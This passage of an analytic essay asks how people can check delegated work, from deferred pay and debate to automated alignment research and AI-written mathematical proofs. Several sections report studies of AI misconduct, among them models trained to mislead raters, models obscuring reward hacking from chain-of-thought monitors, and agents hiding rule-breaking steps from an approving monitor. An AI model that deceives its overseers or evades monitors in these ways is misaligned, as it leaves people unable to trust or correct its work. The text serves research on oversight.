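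Ngo also pointed out that feedback used in training has to take very little time and effort, while people can check a finished system more slowly and carefully. A model that never trains on the careful checks has had no practice at doing well on them specifically, which is a good reason to keep some late evidence out of training. Christiano expected a smaller gap between training feedback and the careful checks than Ngo did, because developers choose training methods that do well on the careful checks. He also thought it realistic to collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans and train on them.

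Christiano offered a test case that favours Ngo's view. Suppose developers train a model on people's ratings after one week and use ratings after one year to decide whether to release it, but care about the judgement people would reach after 100 years. Christiano still saw a significant chance that a model would do well at one year but not indefinitely. With a real delay, nobody could learn the 100-year judgement in time to use it.

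Researchers have tested parts of the argument over shorter timescales. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. After training, the answers were no more accurate, but people accepted wrong ones more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure the gap between approval and correctness, which an ordinary principal would discover late or not at all.

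In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested a way of delaying ratings in simulated shopping, restaurant and course advice. Evaluators saw a plausible outcome of following the advice before they rated it. Models trained on these later ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ones. This suggests that even a simulated wait can help. But a simulation can show within minutes whether a product has the feature a customer wanted, which is much easier than simulating 75 years of corrosion.

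An experiment at OpenAI came closer to Christiano's account of correction. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to read the written reasoning of a model that was learning to program. This monitor was good at spotting when the model cheated on its tests. When the researchers also penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, some cheating stopped, but under strong pressure the model kept cheating at a significant rate and the monitor could no longer detect it from the reasoning. The check was immediate, so the experiment didn't test the effect of years of delay, but it does show that training a model against the faults a monitor detects can produce faults that the monitor misses.

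Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an early step for a result several steps later, so it can favour a plan that sets up an undeserved reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive with a method called MONA, which rewards each step without counting what happens afterwards. To keep the model useful over longer tasks, an overseer also scores each step by how much good it seems likely to do in the long run. In three test settings, including simple worlds where a model could tamper with a sensor, MONA prevented multi-step cheating that ordinary training produced, even when the overseer could not detect the cheating.

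Under MONA, an overseer judges each step instead of waiting for its result, so the method can be only as good as the overseer's forecasts. David Lindner, one of its designers, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that a model can still have an incentive to win approval by bad means within a single step. A bridge design delivered in one piece might be a single step. MONA also does not show whether honesty learned on short tasks carries over to long ones. Tests of this seem to be rare, and the experiments above lasted hours or weeks rather than years.

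### Paying workers who leave before the results appear

Economists have studied a human version of the problem, in which a worker collects the reward and leaves before the faults appear. Dean Foster and Peyton Young examined fund managers in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010). Suppose a manager with no skill puts a $100 million fund into a bet that has a 10% chance of losing everything each year and otherwise gains 11.1%. The bet gains nothing on average, but the manager has a 59% chance of five good years in a row, and the record looks like a skilled manager's until the bet fails. If the fee is 20% of gains, the manager collects about $2.2 million for the first good year.

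Foster and Young proved that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Delaying bonuses or reclaiming them after a loss still leaves room for gaming unless investors can also see what the manager holds and why. So for delegated work in general, paying later may not be enough without some inspection of the work.

Waiting helps when evidence improves with time. In *Only Time Will Tell* (2021), Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp worked out when a principal should pay a worker whose actions have lasting effects. A later bonus can depend on better information, but it costs more because workers usually value money now more highly than their employers do, and want compensation for waiting.

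Suppose careful work costs a worker $1,000 of extra effort and reduces the chance of a fault from 25% to 5%. The principal can't fine the worker, but can promise a bonus after *t* years if no fault has appeared. Let *F* be the share of faults that appear by then, and Δ the difference between the annual rates at which the worker and the principal discount future money. The smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile has an expected cost, in the principal's money today, of

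$1,000 × e^(Δ*t*) × (1 − 0.05*F*) / (0.20*F*).

The table assumes that Δ is 10% and that faults take four years to appear on average, following the exponential pattern found for software security flaws.

| Bonus paid after | Share of faults that have appeared | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22% | $24,700 |
| 3 years | 53% | $12,500 |
| 5 years | 71% | $11,100 |
| 10 years | 92% | $14,100 |

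At delivery *F* is zero, so no bonus would reward care. After one year, most faulty work still looks fine, and the bonus has to be very large to make up for the weak evidence. The bonus is cheapest at about five years, after which the cost of waiting rises faster than the evidence improves. If Δ were 25%, the best date would be a little under three years, when about half the faults would still be hidden.

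This calculation assumes that faults in careless work appear at a known rate. It fails if a worker can delay the faults until after the bonus date, as Foster and Young's unskilled manager often does. In that case, paying the bonus later has the same weakness as Christiano's later check.

An AI model has no salary to forfeit, and its developer may have replaced it by the time a fault appears. The developer can use the late evidence to train a successor, but that does not change the reward the old model received. Deferred payment can therefore affect AI work only through a company. The developer decides how to train the model, and the company that uses it (the deployer) decides which tasks to give it and how carefully to check them. A customer could withhold part of the price from either company until the work has been in use for several years. Legal liability can have a similar effect.

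Companies are in some ways better suited to deferred pay than individual workers. They often outlast any one model and can usually borrow more cheaply, so Δ may be small and they may be able to afford a longer wait. But a bankrupt company cannot repay its customers, and if thousands of customers use the same model, one fault could bring all their claims in the same month. Whoever can prevent the fault also has to be the one who pays. A deployer that cannot see how the developer trained the model can respond mainly by checking more or accepting less.

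## Inspecting the work before results arrive

Inspection can expose Foster and Young's unskilled fund manager before the bet fails, but the principal has to judge the work of someone who may know far more. Whether the principal can realistically do this depends on how hard the work is to check compared with how hard it is to do.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

People often judge things they could not make; someone who has never cooked, for example, can tell that a meal is burnt. Paul Christiano has relied on this difference between judging and making to argue that people could delegate AI safety research to AI systems. Computer science has a precise counterpart in NP, roughly the class of problems whose proposed solutions, such as a completed sudoku, a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

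John Wentworth objects that NP contains only problems with quick checks, so it can't show that checks are quick in general. He also gives a case in which doing the work is easier than checking it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

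One critic replied that customers don't need such a procedure, because if they can't tell whether a program stops, they can send it back and ask for one where the answer is obvious. Another reader gave the example of multiplying two large primes, which takes a moment. Recognising the result as a product of exactly two primes may take a computer years, unless the seller also provides the primes. So a principal can often make checking easier by demanding evidence along with the work, the strictest form being a mathematical proof.

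Sending work back helps only when the principal can see that something is unclear. Wentworth's stronger examples are properties that must hold in every case. A program has no security hole only if it is safe on every possible input, and an attacker needs to find only one that isn't, as with Heartbleed.

Wentworth's critics accept that nobody can easily confirm the absence of flaws, but point out that a correct report of a flaw is usually easy to confirm. Anyone told about Heartbleed, for example, could confirm it with a single malformed request. A principal could therefore have AI systems search for flaws and check only the ones they report. Wentworth answers that people would rarely notice a flaw whose report they could not understand, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Another reader observes that fixing every reported flaw never shows that none remain.

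Wentworth's other kind of counterexample is a quality that buyers don't know to look for. He has often sat at a desk until his neck hurt before realising that the screen was at an awkward angle. Manufacturers gain little by fixing faults that buyers don't notice in the shop, and he thinks most goods have such faults. The harm may also take years to appear. A reader listed hydrogenated vegetable oil among the products that looked like good ideas until people had used them for a long time.

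The usual answer is that checking work can be hard and still be easier than doing it. Noticing what is wrong with a chair is much easier than building a better one, and people gain from buying imperfect goods that they could not have made. This is enough when the delegated work only has to be better than what the principal could do alone. But Wentworth's argument about AI requires only that a single property of an AI system be both essential for safety and hard to check, because easy checks on everything else would not protect anyone if that property were missing.

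Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found AI safety as a field, made the most pessimistic claim of this kind in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He claimed that if an AI produced a plan or invention powerful enough to end the danger from unsafe AI, people could not make it safe to use by checking it first. He argued that it would work through parts of the world that people do not understand, so they could not tell from reading it what it would do.

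Christiano replied the same year that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. He also rejected the idea that safety has to come from one decisive act, since AI could help through many smaller contributions. Yudkowsky's claim covers every possible output, so one decisive plan that people could understand would refute it. Past experience with human research cannot confirm or refute it. The claim matters less if the smaller contributions add up, because people could check each one separately.

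### Following the worker's reasoning

A reviewer can examine how the worker produced the work. The principal gives the reviewer the finished work along with its calculations, a written explanation or a log of the worker's actions. The reviewer then judges whether each step supports the next, or lists decisions that somebody should question.

Inspecting the work itself can reveal faults that a test of the result would miss. Suppose an AI agent has to score other models by counting answers that exactly match a key. If it decides to also count answers with a similar meaning, the program still runs and the existing tests still pass, but the scores no longer mean what the principal thinks they mean. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and studies whether AI monitors can point people to such decisions.

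In one test, Sun and colleagues made 500 changes of this kind to software projects, all of which left the projects' tests passing. Another test used 100 real programming sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did. Monitors saw only the record from before the objection and had to name the decision that needed checking. The best of eight models scored about 0.51 out of 1. A tool that organises the evidence in the record helped seven of the eight, but the best score was still only 0.52. A person who relied on any of these monitors would probably miss many decisions worth questioning. The scores do not measure how well people would use the monitors' reports.

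A record of reasoning also becomes weaker evidence as the worker becomes more capable. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The alibi is convincing partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. If Bob were superintelligent, he could, and the same alibi would prove very little.

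Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. One reader of a string theory textbook might work through the equations, while another might consider the authors' reputations and whether other physicists had reviewed the book. The less a principal understands the work, the more they must rely on what they know about the worker. People usually have good reasons to believe that a human colleague is trying to do good research, but such reasons may be harder to find for an AI.

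### Splitting the work into checkable parts

A principal can divide a piece of work instead of judging it whole. A person or an AI splits a hard question into smaller ones, reviewers answer those, and a rule combines their answers into an overall verdict. In an extreme version that Christiano has described as a thought experiment, a person does a little of the work and hands smaller questions to AI assistants, which split them again until each is small enough to answer immediately.

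Small questions are easier, but there are more of them to get wrong. If a reviewer misjudges each part with probability *e*, and the errors are independent, the chance of judging all *n* parts correctly is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

A reviewer who misjudges 2% of parts has a 36% chance of checking 50 parts without a mistake. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 95%. So splitting up the work is effective if the reviewer is then nearly certain to judge each part correctly, but not if the parts are only somewhat easier to judge than the whole.

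Reviewers also depend on whoever divided the work to include every part, as the missing gusset-plate calculation for the I-35W bridge showed. When an AI worker divides its own work, a principal who doesn't understand the subject may not be able to tell that a part is missing.

Some parts of the work may be hard to judge no matter how finely it is divided. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if the task were broken into many pieces. Physicists might have the same trouble evaluating superhuman work in their own field. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives an example from safety research, in which part of a larger assessment might be deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to the behaviour of another. Experts may disagree about that, and a wrong answer could invalidate the assessment. The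 paper still describes decomposition as useful wherever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but leaves open how often that is true of safety research. Recent experiments in which human judges check divided work seem rare.

### Using other AI systems as critics

An AI critic lists possible flaws in the work for a person to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which written criticism from AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics also reported problems that did not exist.

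False reports matter more when real faults are rare. Suppose a principal receives 200 pieces of work a month, and four of them (2%) are faulty. A critic that flags 80% of the faulty pieces and 10% of the sound ones will flag about 23, of which about three are faulty. This is a good result if a person can settle each report in minutes, since 23 pieces are far fewer than 200. If each report takes a week to settle, people will probably stop reading them.

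Two critics can also give some idea of how many flaws nobody has found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice, and the same method works for faults. If one critic finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *m* flaws are on both lists, then

estimated total = *a* × *b* / *m*.

If two critics list 20 and 15 flaws, and ten flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The lists contain 25 different flaws, so about five remain to be found. But the formula assumes that the critics search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both critics are copies of one model and cannot detect another 30 flaws, their lists will be the same and the estimate will still be 30, although the true total is 60.

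In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Each debater has a reason to expose flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this with 507 people in five experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The debates concerned ten developments in science and technology that few people know about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of at most 100 words. Each judge chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic.

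In a comparison experiment, judges could question a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements, possibly the false one.

| What the judges received | Right before | Right after | Wrong after | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 42.4% | 0.028 |
| A debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | 41.6% | 1.0 |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 51.3% | 1.0 |
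| A debate, with several judges' weighted votes combined | 45.8% | 65.3% | 34.7% | 0.028 |

Debate helped and the single adviser did not, but judges were still wrong in 42% of cases after the debate, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The percentages in the first row fit a group of 92 judges, 38 of them right before the debate and 53 after. For a group of that size, the margin of error around 57.6% is about ten points either way. Judges who ignored the debate and guessed again would also have risen from 41% towards 50%, whereas those with a single adviser started at 51%, so guessing again would not have raised their accuracy. Carro and colleagues describe the benefit as carrying over to related questions, but the rise on those questions was too small to distinguish from chance.

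People did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where they judged correctly 70.1% of the time with the help of debate. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 reached 78.5%. The AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested were less dependable. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance.

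These judges faced debaters somewhat more capable than themselves, and the difference could become much larger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate did better than the other three at a fixed difference in ability, but success in all four fell as the overseen system became stronger. Debate also depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. Worryingly, Carro and colleagues found that when panels of similar judges discussed their answers, judges who were alone in being right gave up their answer more often than judges who were alone in being wrong corrected theirs, even when the judges who were right had been more confident.

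### AI safety research as a test case

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. Several plans for very capable AI depend on other AI systems to do much of this research, because there may be a lot to do and little time. The final result is how a powerful model behaves when it could do serious harm, which nobody can safely test. Developers therefore have to rely on inspection and early signs more than a county does with a bridge.

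Carlsmith separates the research by how people can check it. Researchers can test some of it by experiment, for example whether a training method makes a model lie less. They can repeat such experiments at computer speed and look inside the model, which makes the subject easier to study in some ways than biology. They can check other work with formal methods (mathematics and logic). Carlsmith calls both kinds "normal science", where he thinks people have a fairly good record of telling good work from bad.

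The remaining work is conceptual, such as describing how a future system might fail or planning an overall strategy, and people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith defines conceptual work by the evidence available when someone has to judge it. Einstein's theory of relativity does not qualify, although it was a great conceptual advance, because observations and mathematics could test it. Forecasting is conceptual work because the answer, which will exist one day, is not available when the forecaster delivers the forecast. Feedback delay is therefore part of the definition. Carlsmith considers the human record with such work weak, and points to how long disagreements last in philosophy and politics.

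He is still cautiously optimistic, because AI systems could first do a lot of experimental research on how to inspect conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI critics help people notice the ones they missed. However, planted mistakes may be easier to find than the ones an AI makes on its own.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives reasons to expect that difference. Training on human approval favours errors that reviewers miss, and some errors may also be unlike any a person would make. For example, an AI doing research might save a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) in a file called "scheming_test.py". The file name could then reveal to the model under test what the researchers were looking for. A reviewer used to human work might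 not think to check file names.

The paper's central worry is that a safety assessment could be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all ten rest on the same unproven theory of how models behave. A simple calculation shows how much this matters:

1. Before reading anything, the principal thinks scheming as likely as not.
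2. If the shared theory is right, each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result when the model is safe and a 30% chance when it is scheming.
3. If the theory is wrong, each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result either way, so it tells the principal nothing.

All ten papers are reassuring. A principal who is certain of the theory they share puts the risk of scheming at about one in 59,000, but one who allows a 10% chance that the theory is wrong puts it at one in 11. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would not change the second estimate, but one study that tested the theory itself could change it a great deal.

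A principal could ask an AI to select a few key papers, which would make the connections easier to see, but the principal would then have to trust the AI's selection. The paper also objects more broadly that neither decomposition nor debate has a satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here a developer might release a dangerous model first.

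### Handing over work that people cannot check

At some point inspection may be too slow or too weak, and people will have to decide whether to trust AI systems without it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing risks and choosing a strategy. It says that a rushed handover would be hugely dangerous and gaining time would be much better, but that a rushed handover may be the best option left if developers cannot gain time.

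The essay recommends handing over to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because people can oversee a less capable system more easily. To decide whether a system is ready, developers would go through three steps:

1. Rule out anything that would make the system behave differently in tests, especially scheming.
2. Build tests of how well and how faithfully it does the relevant kinds of work.
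3. Improve the system until it does well, without training it merely to pass those tests.

The tests can include only work that people can judge, but the point of delegating is to get work done that they can't judge. So some tests also have to show that good behaviour carries over from the first kind of work to the second. Carlsmith suggests training a system on easy problems, testing it on harder ones that people can still check, and using the result to predict how it will do on problems they can't check. This is more informative than trusting the system's record on easy work. But nobody can test the final step to problems that people can't check, and a scheming system could behave well on every step before it.

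A Redwood Research essay tentatively estimates a greater than 90% chance that AI systems would manage the risks well with about a month's lead over other dangers, if the handover starts well. Much of the difficulty is in meeting that condition. The essay mostly assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming, except where it discusses choosing less capable systems.

### Ten measurable faults and two rejected papers

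Two studies from the summer of 2026 gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, different kinds of AI research to do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), from Anthropic, had agents work on faults that a computer can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had them work on questions that need expert judgement.

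| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce one of ten known faults in a small AI model | Answer the main question of an unpublished research paper |
| Time | Up to 48 hours, with five agents in parallel | Six days for each paper |
| Judge | Automatic tests, some scored by an AI | The original paper's authors |
| Result | Improvement on all ten faults | Rejection of both papers |

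The ten faults included deception, flattery and making claims that a source does not support. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method closed, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, scored one half. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. They also kept one test hidden from the agents, and the leading method for every fault beat the original model on that test too.

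For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because taking the best of about 150 attempts inflates the AI result. They also found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and others hid a rule-breaking step from the AI monitor that approved their code.

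Kirgis and colleagues chose two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave agents the same questions without the answers. The agents did all the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments and started from ideas much like the original authors' ideas. But the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small and weak tests. The original authors scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6. One objected to "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts to the conclusion that no method of that kind could work.

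AI critics had already raised many of the same objections. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in more than a dozen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. The critics had listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Kirgis and colleagues also had no good AI-written paper to test the critics on, so it is unclear how well the critics could tell good papers from bad ones.

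The contrast fits Carlsmith's division, but the studies differ in more than how easily people can check the work. Publishing at a top conference is a higher standard than improving a small model's scores, and agents that receive a score after every attempt can learn from it. Two papers are also a very small sample, and their judges knew that an AI had written them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models. A closer comparison would give the same agents measurable and open-ended questions on one topic, with the same time and tools.

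The original authors could reject the papers with confidence partly because they had spent months on the same questions. Few principals will have done the work themselves before they inspect it, since people usually delegate to avoid that effort. A less thorough inspection might have led to a different decision. One of the automatic reviewing tools that the agents consulted produced a recommendation to accept early drafts, which both agents cited in their final reports.

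## Mathematical proofs checked by human readers

The researchers who rejected the two AI-written papers had to decide whether a few experiments supported a broad conclusion. A mathematical proof should be easier to check because it contains all its own evidence. A reader could find a wrong step as soon as it is written, without waiting for later events to reveal it. The only feedback delay is the time until someone notices the error and traces it to a particular step.

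In practice, that has taken anything from two months to nearly sixty years, even for proofs of well-known claims.

| Proof | Made public | Error found | How it came to light | Was the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe, on colouring maps | 1879 | 1890 | Heawood drew a map on which the method fails | Yes, proved in 1976 |
| Dulac, on limit cycles | 1923 | About 1981 | Ilyashenko re-examined the argument | Probably |
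| Kapranov and Voevodsky, on ∞-groupoids | 1991 | 1998 | Simpson reached a result that contradicted it | No |
| Wiles, on Fermat's Last Theorem | June 1993 | August 1993 | A referee asked about one step | Yes, repaired in September 1994 |

### How readers found the four errors

Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, claimed to prove that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. He took out a region with at most five neighbours, coloured the rest of the map and put the region back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a chain of connected regions. With five neighbours he sometimes needed two swaps, and he did not notice that the first could spoil the second. Readers accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood published a map on which this happens. In the meantime the physicist Peter Guthrie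 Tait had published a second proof, which was also wrong.

Henri Dulac's error was subtler. A limit cycle is a closed loop that the nearby paths of a changing system spiral towards or away from. Dulac claimed that any system described by polynomials in two variables has only finitely many. He followed a path once around, measured how far from its starting point *x* it came back, and approximated that distance by a series of terms. If every term was zero, he concluded that the distance was zero. But the function

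e^(−1/*x*) × sin(1/*x*)

also has a series in which every term is zero, and it crosses zero infinitely often as *x* shrinks. Each crossing could be another limit cycle. Yulij Ilyashenko recognised the gap about 58 years after Dulac's paper. He and Jean Écalle each published a new proof in the early 1990s, both of them book-length, and in 2024 Melvin Yeung reported a gap in Ilyashenko's.

In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky claimed that certain algebraic objects, called ∞-groupoids, could record everything about a shape that survives stretching and bending. Seven years later, Carlos Simpson argued that this fails even for an ordinary sphere. He did not identify the wrong step in their proof, so it was unclear who had made the mistake. Voevodsky wrote in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014) that he remained sure of his result until the autumn of 2013, fifteen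 years after Simpson's objection. Other mathematicians had stopped using the result by then.

Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. The journal sent the manuscript of about 200 pages to six referees, who divided it among themselves. One of them, Nicholas Katz, worked through his part line by line and emailed Wiles questions. Wiles could answer nearly all of them, but one in late August exposed a gap that took him and Richard Taylor another year to get around.

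### What makes discovery fast or slow

The number of careful readers matters a great deal. If *n* people a year read a proof closely, and each has a chance *q* of spotting the error, then

average wait in years ≈ 1 / (*n* × *q*).

If each close reading has a 20% chance of catching an error, the error lasts about six months with ten readings a year and about 25 years with one reading every five years. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had only six referees, but each had to look for errors in a particular part, and the theorem was famous enough to justify months of their time.

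Others who build on a result may also expose an error by running into a contradiction, but they can miss it for years. Voevodsky described a second error of his own, in a 1993 paper that several groups studied in seminars and used in their work without noticing the mistake. He found it in 1999–2000, while giving lectures at which the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky thought that readers seldom check a technical argument in detail when they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. Here, *n* in the formula was high but *q* was close to zero.

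Errors in a proof are especially hard to find when the theorem is true. Nobody could have refuted Kempe's proof by finding a map that needed five colours, because no such map exists. People who relied on his theorem would never have got a wrong answer from it, so only someone examining the proof could find the fault.

Correct proofs also take time to check. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, about three-dimensional shapes, in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians did not finish detailed accounts confirming it until 2006. Some proofs never get a clear verdict, and publishing the full argument does not make it checkable if hardly anyone can follow it. Shinichi Mochizuki released about 500 pages on the abc conjecture, a problem about whole numbers, in 2012. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a serious gap in 2018, Mochizuki denied it, and a journal published the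 proof in 2021 although most specialists remained unconvinced.

### Error rates and the First Proof test

Like the Comet and the I-35W bridge, these famous cases can't show how common such errors are or how long a typical one lasts. Systematic data seem to be scarce. Maurice Lecat published a book of mathematicians' errors in 1935, and Joseph Grcar studied published corrections in *Errors and Corrections in Mathematics Literature* (2013), but both could count only errors that someone had already found. To estimate the real rate, experts would have to recheck a random sample of papers, which is slow and brings them little credit.

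In February 2026, experts reviewed AI-written proofs for First Proof, a fixed set of ten research problems. Eleven mathematicians had posed the problems and never published their solutions. According to The Sociable, AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up, so a principal who accepted every proof would have been wrong about eight of them.

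OpenAI also tried the problems with a model it was still training. Experts helped it judge the answers, but the number of correct solutions remained unsettled. One statement listed at least six solutions as probably correct, another listed five, and mathematicians had found possible gaps in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Ten problems are a small sample, and models have since improved so much that the 80% failure rate is mainly of historical interest.

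### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub, nearly all written by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 groups of related results, in fields from geometry to theoretical computer science. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The summaries alone fill about 40 pages, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

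Many of the results come with a version in Lean, which lets a computer check the steps, but reports give different counts. Infobae gives the repository's figure of about 42% of main results, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI claimed 300, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 of the 372 problems. These figures are probably compatible, since 300 is 42% of the 722 manuscripts, while 127 is 34% of the problems. By any of these counts, most of the work had no such check.

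OpenAI made its first withdrawals on 7 October, within a day of releasing the manuscripts. It withdrew three because of a sign error, a mix-up between plus and minus. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements, clarify assumptions and update one citation. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that the three withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs.

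Press accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, and Mint, citing Retraction Watch, also credits the company. Infobae relays a report in *Scientific American* that experts found it. OpenAI's version has better support, but it is the company's account of its own conduct. Both versions could be true if an outside reader spotted the error independently. If the audit did find it, the same audit could have found it before publication. One of the withdrawn papers is dated 18 September, so the error was at least 19 days old.

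The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. That figure covers only what surfaced in one day, so it is a poor estimate of the final error rate. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to emerge. Andrew Sutherland of MIT thought most of the proofs would be correct or fixable, but that some would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

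Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Even a low rate of convincing but wrong proofs on those problems could make a much larger share of the published answers wrong. Suppose each group answers one problem, and that for 1% of the problems it could not solve, the model produced a wrong proof that passed OpenAI's selection. With 4,000 problems posed, about 37 of the 372 published answers would be wrong, or one in ten. The model's instructions may have raised this risk, because they required it to present a full solution even if the problem was open. Readers could judge OpenAI's selection much better if they knew how many convincing but wrong proofs it had caught.

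### Praise, complaints and the reading load

Some mathematicians were delighted by the result, which is related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a human who had proved it would instantly win a Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the start of a new era.

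Others objected to the form of the release. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited earlier work better than before. A senior colleague of Lee's could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, and Townsend thought the company should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* quotes a statement in which the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and called the release "a demonstration of power".

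Much of the anger concerns who has to do the reading. If an expert needs 40 hours to check one paper, then

722 papers × 40 hours = 28,880 hours,

which is about 16 years of work for one person at 1,800 hours a year. A hundred mathematicians who each gave four hours a week would need about 72 weeks. The average result took the model about three hours of computing, and the papers in an average group would take nearly 80 hours to read.

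Forty hours per paper is an assumption and may be too low. Many of the papers are over 100 pages long, and Lee points out that referees can take years to check a long technical paper. At 100 hours each, the total is 40 working years. If readers left out the 300 or so manuscripts with Lean proofs, the total at forty hours each would fall to about nine years, though someone would still have to confirm that each Lean version proved what the paper claimed.

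Reading every paper once would also miss some errors. If 5% of the papers contain a serious mistake and a careful reader has a 60% chance of catching it, about 14 of the 36 faulty papers would still go undetected after 28,880 hours of reading.

Only a few specialists can check any given paper, and other mathematicians' time is also no substitute for theirs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been checked in Lean. He expected the mathematical community to take a long time to accept the results. Mathematicians will read papers on famous problems first, so an error in an obscure paper could last for decades, as Dulac's did.

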